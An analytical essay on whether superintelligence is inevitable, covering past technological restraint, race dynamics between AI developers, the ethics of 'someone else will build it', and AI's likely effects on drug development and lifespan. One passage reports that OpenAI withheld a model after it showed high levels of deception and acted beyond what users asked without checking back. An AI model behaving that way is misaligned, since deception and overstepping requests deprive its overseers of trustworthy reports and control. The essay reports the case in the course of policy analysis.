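Geoengineering here means reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost only $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefit. Opponents argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also blocked small experiments that could help test its safety. For decades the subject was close to taboo among climate scientists. That norm broke down quickly once Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke it by publishing a paper on geoengineering in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, although nobody has yet deployed the technology on a large scale.

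Nuclear plants at first became cheaper as engineers built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led to fewer plants and fewer experiments with new designs. Engineers therefore learned less and costs rose, which further discouraged building. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Italy banned nuclear power, while France kept building plants.

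In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran the first Covid-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Korzekwa attributes much of this delay to the fact that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for holding back something useful.

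Korzekwa's biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone in a position to act was really tempted. The benefits were enormous in total but spread across the public. Pfizer would not necessarily have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, and no company could have charged everyone who would benefit from a cooler climate. He can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. But some of the value was easier to capture. Replacing coal with nuclear power could save tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States, and governments spend money on public health for its own sake.

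This doubt is central to the dispute because Barnett and colleagues predict that people will not forgo a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages to those who adopt it. A technology that mostly benefits other people is a weak test of that prediction. The three cases do refute the broader claim that people always develop whatever is valuable to society.

These cases show that people can hold a technology back, but also that doing so can be a mistake. Korzekwa thinks that public support for current nuclear safety rules is badly misguided. If the estimate for challenge trials is even roughly right, caution about the risk to a few volunteers led to at least a hundred thousand avoidable deaths.

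Human reproductive cloning and heritable gene editing come closer to outright prohibition. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the three decades since Dolly the sheep. Barnett and colleagues reasonably reply that cloning offers no quick advantage, so it is another weak test of their prediction. In 2018, however, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The norm against editing embryos has kept the practice from becoming ordinary medicine, but it did not stop one researcher from doing it.

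### How far the cases carry over to AI

That difference matters a great deal for AI. Korzekwa points out that the danger from most past technologies grew with the number of copies. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a policy that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. If a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a policy that prevented 99% of attempts might still fail. By that standard, controls on gene editing failed in 2018, and even those on nuclear power would be too weak.

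The incentives to develop AI are also stronger. A company that builds a useful AI system can sell access to it, so Korzekwa expects developers to capture AI's value more easily than anyone could capture the benefits of nuclear power or geoengineering. AI is also past the early stage when a few senior scientists could make it taboo, because many people have already built careers on it.

AI could be easier to control if building powerful systems takes large facilities and equipment that inspectors can track, which would also make the experience with nuclear power more relevant. Inspectors would still have a harder job, since a reactor under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Limits on building plants slowed nuclear engineering, but it is unclear whether limits on using AI would slow its development in the same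 way. Developers might learn enough from internal testing to build dangerous systems while releasing very little to the public.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it could have profited from and had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports the explanation given by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as a major expected improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so OpenAI was giving up something substantial.

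OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a successor called GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Customers waited only 17 to 47 days longer for a new top model, depending on which day in October the company had in mind. In the meantime, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra. It also released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

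OpenAI's restraint delayed a release by weeks. The company had already built the model and was trying to release a safer one, not to stop AI development. No government or rival took part. The episode is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a short delay for safety, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how long a rule binding every developer could last.

### Which kinds of inevitability the record supports

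History offers good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable to an important technology that many people can see coming. It offers fair evidence that somebody will eventually build such a technology if research continues, a claim close to Bostrom's completion conjecture. Superintelligence is such a technology, if it is possible at all.

The historical record gives much less support to claims that a technology's date, form or widespread use is inevitable. The maser could have been built decades earlier, nuclear power grew in France while Italy gave it up, and Mesoamericans used wheels only on toys. Neither Merton's work nor the Aztec example supports a specific date, such as the claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2045 whatever governments do.

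Under the definition of inevitability used here, the hardest claim to establish is that every feasible policy would fail. Most of the failures that Barnett and colleagues cite were attempts by one or a few countries to control something that others remained free to develop. Britain could not stop Belgians from building machines, and the United States could not stop foreigners from writing encryption software. Nuclear weapons are the partial exception, because most countries eventually joined a treaty against their spread. Five countries had already tested the bomb by then. Only nine have it today, and the treaty has probably helped to keep that number low.

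In no past case did all the countries able to build a technology this profitable reach a binding agreement on it before anyone had built it. The incentives Barnett and colleagues describe are a good reason to expect such an agreement to be hard to reach and keep. But they don't justify 95% confidence that it would fail, and without that confidence we can't conclude from the historical record that superintelligence is inevitable by any particular date.

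## What inevitability does and does not imply about how to act

Even if the evidence were stronger and superintelligence were inevitable by 2045, it would not follow without further premises that superintelligence is good, that nobody deserves blame for building it, or that people can only adapt to it. Other people reason in the opposite direction, concluding that humanity can stop superintelligence because it is dangerous. That conclusion also needs a further premise, and people usually leave out such premises in all four cases.

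### Four inferences

To infer that a technology is good because it is inevitable is to draw an evaluation from a description. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that moral writers often pass from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. The inference would work if whatever is bound to happen were good, but few people would accept that premise, since earthquakes are bound to happen too. Competition favours technologies that benefit their adopters, which is partly why several countries have nuclear weapons, so we also cannot assume the more plausible premise that it favours technologies that benefit people in general. Anyone who could show that superintelligence will benefit people in general would not need to argue that it is inevitable, because they would already have shown that it is desirable.

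According to the principle that *ought implies can*, people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. If superintelligence is inevitable, nobody can prevent it, so nobody has a duty to prevent it or deserves blame for failing to. But the principle doesn't excuse developers for helping to build it, or for building it carelessly, since they can refrain from both.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats the release of a powerful model as a moral choice by the head of the company. He compares it to the choice of a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. If the driver jumped without asking, saying that another driver would have done the same would be a poor excuse.

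"Bad, so it can be stopped" also uses the principle that ought implies can, this time in reverse:

- Superintelligence would be a disaster, so people ought to stop it.
- People ought to do only what they can do.
- So people can stop it.

The mistake is in the first line. If superintelligence would be a disaster, it would be *better* if people stopped it, but we can't say that they *ought* to stop it unless we already know that they can.

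How bad a technology is still affects how avoidable it is, because danger can remove the incentive to build it. Grace (2022) observes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the whole world avoids eating sand without any treaty, because almost nobody gains from eating it. If superintelligence would probably kill its builders, building it is a bad choice for them too, and accurate information about the danger might be enough to stop them.

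If a technology is inevitable, it can't be prevented permanently, but it doesn't follow that adapting to it is the only sensible response. People might still delay it, change its design or do safety work before it arrives. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure as overwhelming, and so count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. She replies that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, of which people need to use only a tiny part well. Adapting afterwards may also be too late. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* argues that if a technology will probably do serious harm before anyone can develop remedies, people need to design it beforehand to reduce the risk.

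If superintelligence will arrive under every feasible policy, it makes no sense to judge policies against a world without it. But its inevitability does not settle when it will arrive, what form it will take, how safe it will be or who will build it.

Even this is only approximately true, because "inevitable" here means at least 95% likely, not certain. Suppose the strictest feasible policy lowers the chance of superintelligence from 99% to 95%, and superintelligence, if built, has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The policy then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that prevents 32 million deaths in expectation. The policy's drawbacks might still outweigh this benefit, but the inevitability of superintelligence is not a reason to skip the comparison.

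### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

An individual developer can offer the narrower excuse that its own choice changes nothing because, as Amodei believes, its rivals would build the technology anyway. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, made the same argument about weapons in 2002. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him saying that if Britain closed its defence industry, the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

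The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons even though he agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research. If the excuse justifies his choice, it seems to justify a hired killer's or a police torturer's equally well, because someone else will always take those jobs too.

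Glover separates the claim "I make almost no difference" from the claim "I make no difference". He answers the first claim by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The bandits then begin to have moral doubts, so on the second raid each takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit decides he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each act counts as its fraction of the total, not as zero.

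Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics course, records a student's objection that a person's fraction of a harm may be too small to make an act wrong, as with one driver's share of Los Angeles smog. That is fair for smog, but extinction is such a large harm that even small fractions of it matter. If 10,000 engineers together raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each one's share is 8,000 expected deaths, given a world population of about 8 billion.

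The bandit example doesn't settle cases of replacement, though, because if another bandit would have taken the same bean, the villager loses it anyway. Glover responds by looking for side effects of refusing. The scientist who refuses weapons work could do more useful research elsewhere. His refusal might also make such work slightly less respectable, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. One engineer's resignation could similarly encourage others to resign.

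But Glover admits that side effects don't always make refusing the job the better choice. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking it. Many people would still refuse, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. Glover is unconvinced, because the person who refuses avoids taking part, but others may be worse off as a result. He thinks the principle appeals to people partly because they confuse judging acts with judging character, though we can admire someone for refusing and still think the refusal was a mistake.

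Christensen points out in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that before claiming their sales make no difference, arms sellers must know more than that other suppliers exist. They must also know how much the others would supply, when, at what price and whether their governments would allow it. An extra seller may drive prices down, so that an oppressive government can afford more weapons. Similarly, an extra AI developer might add to the total effort and put pressure on its rivals instead of replacing another company. Christensen also sketches the objection that a seller who profits from other people's vulnerability without doing anything to relieve it is exploiting them, whatever the consequences of the sale.

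The philosopher William MacAskill takes replacement more seriously. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he says the difference a person makes is what they achieve minus what their replacement would have achieved. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, the doctor's contribution is one life a week. MacAskill defends working for a petrochemical company in order to donate the salary on these grounds. But he won't defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, partly because he thinks there are strong moral reasons against such work apart from its consequences. People who agree on the probabilities could therefore still disagree about whether risking everyone's life by building advanced AI is more like working for a petrochemical company or working as a hit man.

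The consequences themselves are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose one developer is deciding whether to join the race to build superintelligence.

| Choice | Chance that superintelligence arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 88% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Join carefully | 90% | 9% | 8.1% |
| Join and speed up the race | 90% | 10.5% | 9.45% |

The developer is right that its choice hardly affects whether superintelligence arrives. But joining lowers the total risk in one case and raises it in the other because the two cases differ in safety. Joining makes arrival slightly more likely, so it is safer than abstaining only if the developer brings the chance of catastrophe, should superintelligence arrive, below 8.8% ÷ 0.90, or about 9.8%.

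The claim that others will build it anyway matters to this calculation. If abstaining cut the chance of arrival to 80%, the total risk would be 8.0%, and abstaining would be safer than joining carefully. When the claim is true, the decision depends almost entirely on how the developer would affect safety, which is a separate question. Developers are also poor judges of that effect. A company may sincerely intend to join carefully and still speed up the race because its rivals hurry to keep pace. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

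### When a forecast makes itself true

The calculation treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, but rivals decide partly by guessing what everyone else will do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to build, with the following payoffs (A's first).

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A does better by abstaining too, since 4 is more than 3. If B builds, A does better by building, since 2 is more than 0. The same is true for B. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both abstain and one where both build, because in each neither developer gains by changing course alone. Both prefer the outcome in which they abstain.

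Which one they reach depends on what they expect. If A thinks that B will build with probability *p*, abstaining is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and building is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Abstaining is better only if *p* is below one third. Two developers who each put the chance at 40% will both build, and each will then think the forecast was right, even though neither would have built if both had put it at 20%.

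Trust is harder when there are more developers. Suppose there are six, and a single builder is enough to leave every abstainer with nothing. Even if each developer thinks every rival is 90% likely to abstain, the chance that all five rivals abstain is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one rival builds, which is above one third, so all six build.

If the payoff for building alone is 5 instead of 3, building is better whatever the other developer does, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. Both developers then build and get 2 each, even if they trust each other perfectly. A treaty that penalizes building can change this. If the penalty is 1.5, building alone is worth 3.5 and building together is worth 0.5. Both abstaining is then a stable outcome again, because 3.5 is less than 4. If the penalty is 3, building is never worthwhile.

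In her essay, Grace argues that people assume AI developers are in an arms race, in which building is always the better choice, without checking whether the payoffs fit. In her version of the arms race, a developer who builds loses one unit, and one who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. She then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten. If the other player abstains, abstaining is worth 0 and building −1 on average. If the other player builds, abstaining is worth −10 and building −6. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, as in the first game above.

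With the payoffs in Grace's model, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never better if it is above 90%. Between those figures there are two stable outcomes. But she stresses that she made the numbers up, and the lower figure depends heavily on how bad extinction is. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, making it ten times as bad as losing the race, the lower figure falls to about 8%. On those assumptions, someone who accepts Musk's earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction is not in an arms race and should abstain if others will.

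Racing can be a mistake even when a rival is certain to race. Grace built another model in which unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a developer who puts everything into safety gives up a 50% chance of being first. Half of its safety work carries over to the rival. With the values she chose, the developer should still put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. She doesn't think her models are very good, but they show that the case for racing depends on numbers that few people have tried to estimate.

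Nobody can say with confidence which game the real developers are in. A company head who puts the risk at 1% is in an arms race by Grace's reckoning, while a rival who puts it at 20% may not be. Personal incentives also matter, since wealth and fame come early and a disaster would come later. Axios reports that people at AI companies want governments to impose restraint on them all. We would expect this if building is always the better choice for each company, but equally if they would all rather abstain and just don't trust each other.

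The answer affects what diplomacy could achieve. Grace suggests that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in a good position to propose that both slow down. In the game with two stable outcomes, a credible proposal might be enough. If each country does best by building while the other holds back, each would be tempted to agree and then cheat, so they would also need inspections and penalties.

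### Inevitability as rhetoric

If expectations can decide the outcome, it matters what influential people say about the future. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds that both writers distance themselves from AI hype before making sweeping predictions, and that both present advanced AI as the next step in human progress. He also finds that both acknowledge risks without weakening their optimistic story, and make companies like their own seem indispensable without mentioning commercial interests. Altman, for instance, sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked", which leaves out people's decisions to fund it.

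Barkett's evidence that Amodei treats AI as inevitable is weaker. In the passage Barkett relies on, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". That is a hedged claim about politics, not about whether AI will arrive. Amodei did call powerful AI probably inevitable in his 2026 essay, so Barkett's description fits his later writing better.

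Barkett thinks the essays are similar because of the companies' shared position, and not only their leaders' personalities. Two essays are weak evidence for this. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He also finds that they combine utopian promises with claims of inevitable progress, and mention risks mainly to present more technology as the solution. But the executives' views varied widely and grew further apart after the release of ChatGPT, which we would not expect if their position in the industry dictated what they wrote.

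Critics sometimes mistake a weaker claim for a claim of inevitability. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, for example, illustrates the view that AGI is inevitable with Altman's statement that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", but Altman claimed only that AGI is feasible.

Arguments other than inevitability can also discourage people from questioning a technology. In *The Future Is Rosie?*, a paper for the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Riek and Irani (2025) try to refute five arguments they often hear from engineers: that nobody wants the jobs machines are taking, that labour shortages make automation necessary, that machines will assist workers instead of replacing them, that better jobs will appear, and that everyone will have more leisure. They think these arguments disempower engineers by discouraging them from questioning their own projects. Only the argument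 about labour shortages comes close to a claim of inevitability, and the others mostly make automation sound harmless or desirable. Riek and Irani call their paper a "motivated literature review" and write openly in support of workers, so it is better evidence about the five arguments than about how engineers respond to them.

A speaker's interest in a forecast is a reason to give their word less weight, though it doesn't show that the forecast is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence is inevitable, and expects the head of an AI company to call it inevitable 90% of the time whether or not it is. Hearing the claim should then leave the listener at 60%. If the company head would instead make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false, the listener should move up to about 69%. People who campaign for a prohibition also deserve less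 weight on this question, since they need the public to believe that a prohibition could work.

Such claims could still change what happens, although these studies didn't measure their effect. In the game with two stable outcomes, a developer who thinks its rival has a 30% chance of building should abstain. If the rival's confident public forecasts raise that estimate to 40%, the developer should build, even though nothing about the technology has changed.

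## What AI could do for medicine and ageing, and how fast

Much of the case that advanced AI is desirable rests on medicine. The best-known version is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024. Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, predicts that powerful AI would let people make 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress in 5 to 10 years. By then, he expects reliable ways to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more and the human lifespan might double to about 150 years.

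Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, meaning something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought this could happen as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still put it one or two years away, or possibly much further. Even if the best systems of late 2026 qualified, the period would only just have started, so it is too early to check his prediction, although people can already check its premises.

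### Amodei's reasoning and its limits

Amodei estimates that a few tools and methods, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include CRISPR, which lets scientists edit chosen genes, and mRNA vaccines. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many come later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. He is imagining AI that does a biologist's whole job, including directing lab robots or human assistants, rather than just analysing data.

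He concedes that cells can take days to grow and animal experiments can take months, that biological data are often too noisy to isolate a single effect, and that some discoveries have to wait for others. He is therefore very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, and he says his list of expected advances is "not based on any rigorous methodology".

The argument is weakest where it moves from discoveries to treatments. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. At that pace, a discovery AI made in its first month would reach patients after Amodei's ten years were up. His forecast depends on trials speeding up about as much as discovery does. He thinks they can, because he believes many trials are slow mainly because the drugs barely work, and it takes large studies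 to evaluate such drugs. Regulators authorised mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in about nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase 2, researchers look for signs that the drug works in patients. In phase 3, they try to confirm those signs in a larger group before a regulator decides whether to approve the drug.

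Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, is the best test of what AI can add. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. About five million people have it, and they survive for an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led a trial of the drug. Insilico used one AI system to choose a target, a protein called TNIK that helps drive the scarring, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that Insilico took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the drug candidate. It also reports a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

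Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 54 patients one of three doses of rentosertib and 17 a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rarer ones.

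The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. Improvement is unusual in this disease, which normally only gets worse. But with fewer than 20 patients in each group, the averages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. Together, these imply that the drug's advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about −10 to +250 mL, so chance could explain it. According to BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row*, the placebo group's fall was first announced as 62.3 mL, which made the drug look better than the published figure does. Data on quality of life were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived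 Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, although patients on the highest dose reported improvements in coughing.

Insilico has since started a phase 3 trial that should settle whether the drug works. It plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). The results can't arrive before the second half of 2027.

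Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further than rentosertib. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it using physics simulations and machine learning, and the drugmaker Takeda later bought it. In a trial that compared it directly with Sotyktu, an existing pill, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14% on Sotyktu. Takeda has phase 3 data on nearly 3,000 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration expects to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). This evidence is much stronger than any for rentosertib, but it shows that these methods can help design a better molecule for a known target, not that they can find a new one. Doctors already knew that blocking zasocitinib's target protein helps, because Sotyktu blocks it too.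 With rentosertib, Insilico is betting that its AI also found the right target.

It is still too early to tell whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often in general. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 21 successes among 24 completed phase 1 trials, or 88%, and 4 among 10 in phase 2, or 40%. For comparison, the industry group BIO and its partners (2021), in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, found that 52% of all drugs passed phase 1, 29% passed phase 2, 58% passed phase 3 and regulators approved 91% of the rest. Multiplying these rates gives the chance that a drug entering trials will reach patients:

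0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 = 0.08, or about 8%.

Replacing the first figure with 88% would raise this to about 13%. That would be a large gain, but passing phase 1 mostly shows that a drug is tolerable. Most drugs that fail in phase 2 fail because they don't help patients, and the evidence for AI in that phase is thin. With 4 successes in 10 trials, the true success rate could be anything from about 12% to 74%.

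### Why faster discovery is not enough

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover, seven to test and one to approve.

| Scenario | Discovery | Trials | Approval | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 8.4 |
| Trials also twice as fast | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Everything ten times faster | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Discovering drugs ten times faster cuts total development time by only 30%, and discovering them instantly would still leave eight years. Rentosertib's history follows this pattern. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a candidate, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. In February 2021, Insilico announced the molecule that became rentosertib, but phase 3 didn't begin until more than five years later.

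A shorter wait for each drug also doesn't mean more drugs. Suppose companies can afford to put 100 candidates a year into trials, and 8 of them reach patients. If AI generates 1,000 candidates no better than the old ones, companies can still test only 100 and get 8 drugs. If AI instead doubles the share that succeed, the same 100 candidates yield 16. So the phase 2 success rate probably matters more to patients than how fast a computer can generate molecules.

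Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly society benefits. They treat the prediction of a century's progress in a few years as technological determinism, in which superintelligence overcomes every obstacle. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who spends much of his essay on obstacles. But he expects intelligence to find more and more ways around them, while Kapoor and colleagues think people will have to reform institutions deliberately.

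They are just as critical of people who point out that trials are the bottleneck and stop there. They think the next question is whether drug testing can be made faster, for instance by replacing some experiments with computer simulations. Part of the delay may have nothing to do with AI. Regulators could have allowed challenge trials during the pandemic in 2020, which might have saved a month or more.

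AI could shorten trials by producing better drugs. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. This supports Amodei's view that trials are slow because most drugs barely work. AI might also predict which drugs will fail before anyone pays for a trial, and McTiernan reports that Insilico used such predictions to guide rentosertib's development.

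Evidence of safety is harder to speed up. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. Checking a more effective drug for rare side effects takes just as many people, and a harm that takes five years to appear still takes five years to observe. There are also good reasons to be cautious about AI in medicine. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals adopted widely before researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases.

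Amodei's timetable therefore seems too optimistic for most diseases unless regulators accept simulations in place of many human trials. A smaller speed-up looks quite likely. If discovery becomes ten times faster, trials twice as fast and candidates twice as likely to succeed, patients will get twice as many drugs from the same number of candidates, and each will arrive about seven years sooner.

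### Why curing diseases adds few years

Even a large increase in new drugs would lengthen life less than most people expect. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. In rich countries today they double about every eight years, so the death rate at age *x* is roughly

*m*(*x*) = *m*₀ × 2^(*x*/8),

where *m*₀ is a constant. Suppose medicine halves the death rate at every age. Halving the rate has the same effect as subtracting 8 from *x*, so a 70-year-old now faces the risk that a 62-year-old used to face. Everyone's risk is the risk of someone eight years younger, and people live about eight years longer.

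More generally, cutting death rates at every age by a fraction *c* adds about 8 × log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) years.

| Cut in death rates at every age | Approximate years gained |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

A complete cure for cancer would add only about three years to the average life in many rich countries, even though cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths there. Most people who avoid dying of cancer at 75 die of something else within fifteen years or so, because their risk of heart disease, stroke and dementia keeps doubling as they age. But the people whom the cure saved would gain much more than three years, and many others would avoid a painful illness.

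Curing diseases would raise life expectancy from 80 to 150 only if it cut death rates at every age more than 400-fold. Amodei calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood. A child saved from measles may gain 75 years, while an 80-year-old saved from a heart attack typically gains fewer than ten. Amodei acknowledges this and says a second doubling would require slowing ageing.

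### What the demographic record shows

Recent trends make it seem less likely that ordinary medical progress will produce very long lives. Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. They found that life expectancy was rising more slowly than before, and concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless people find a way to slow ageing.

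Demographers have announced limits like this before and been wrong. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) showed that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen by almost three months a year since 1840. It had passed one proposed limit after another, on average within five years of the limit being proposed.

More recently, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used several methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. They predict that none of these generations will live to 100 on average, which supports Olshansky and colleagues. But they attribute more than half of the slowdown in life expectancy gains to death rates among children under five, which had already fallen so low that they could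 hardly fall further. That part of the slowdown doesn't show that old people are approaching a biological limit.

None of this refutes Amodei, because Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for treatments that slow ageing, which are what he predicts. Nobody had such a treatment between 1990 and 2019, so data from those years can't show whether one is possible. Going by those data, without a breakthrough in ageing, people in rich countries will probably gain a few more years of life this century, not decades.

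### Slowing ageing itself

Slowing ageing means making the death rate double less often. A death rate of 0.05% a year at age 30 is typical of a rich country. If it doubles every 8 years, people die at about 83 on average. If a treatment taken from age 30 made it double every 16 years instead, they would live to about 121. That gain of 38 years is nearly five times the gain from halving death rates at every age. Raising the average to 150 would require a doubling time of about 23 years. If the death rate stopped rising at age 30, people that age would live another 2,000 years on average. Bostrom gets a life expectancy of 1,400 years from the same kind of calculation.

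Slowing ageing helps people less if they start late. Someone who began the same treatment at 60 would gain about 13 years instead of 38. Older people alive today would benefit more from a treatment that repaired existing damage, if anyone could develop one.

Nobody has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in people. Amodei points out that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, but many treatments that work in rodents fail in humans. A direct test in people would also have to be very large. Suppose researchers gave 70-year-olds a drug that halved the rate of ageing and followed them for three years. Deaths would fall by only about 6%, because the treated and untreated groups would start with the same risk of death and the gap would widen slowly. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 135,000 volunteers. A treatment that repaired damage and immediately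 gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 62-year-olds would halve deaths from the start, and a trial would need only about 1,600 volunteers to detect the effect.

Researchers could avoid these enormous trials if they had a quick, reliable measure of how fast someone is ageing. Amodei guesses that such a measure may be the most important thing the field lacks. He adds that it must stay accurate even when researchers design drugs to improve the reading, since a drug might change the reading without affecting ageing itself.

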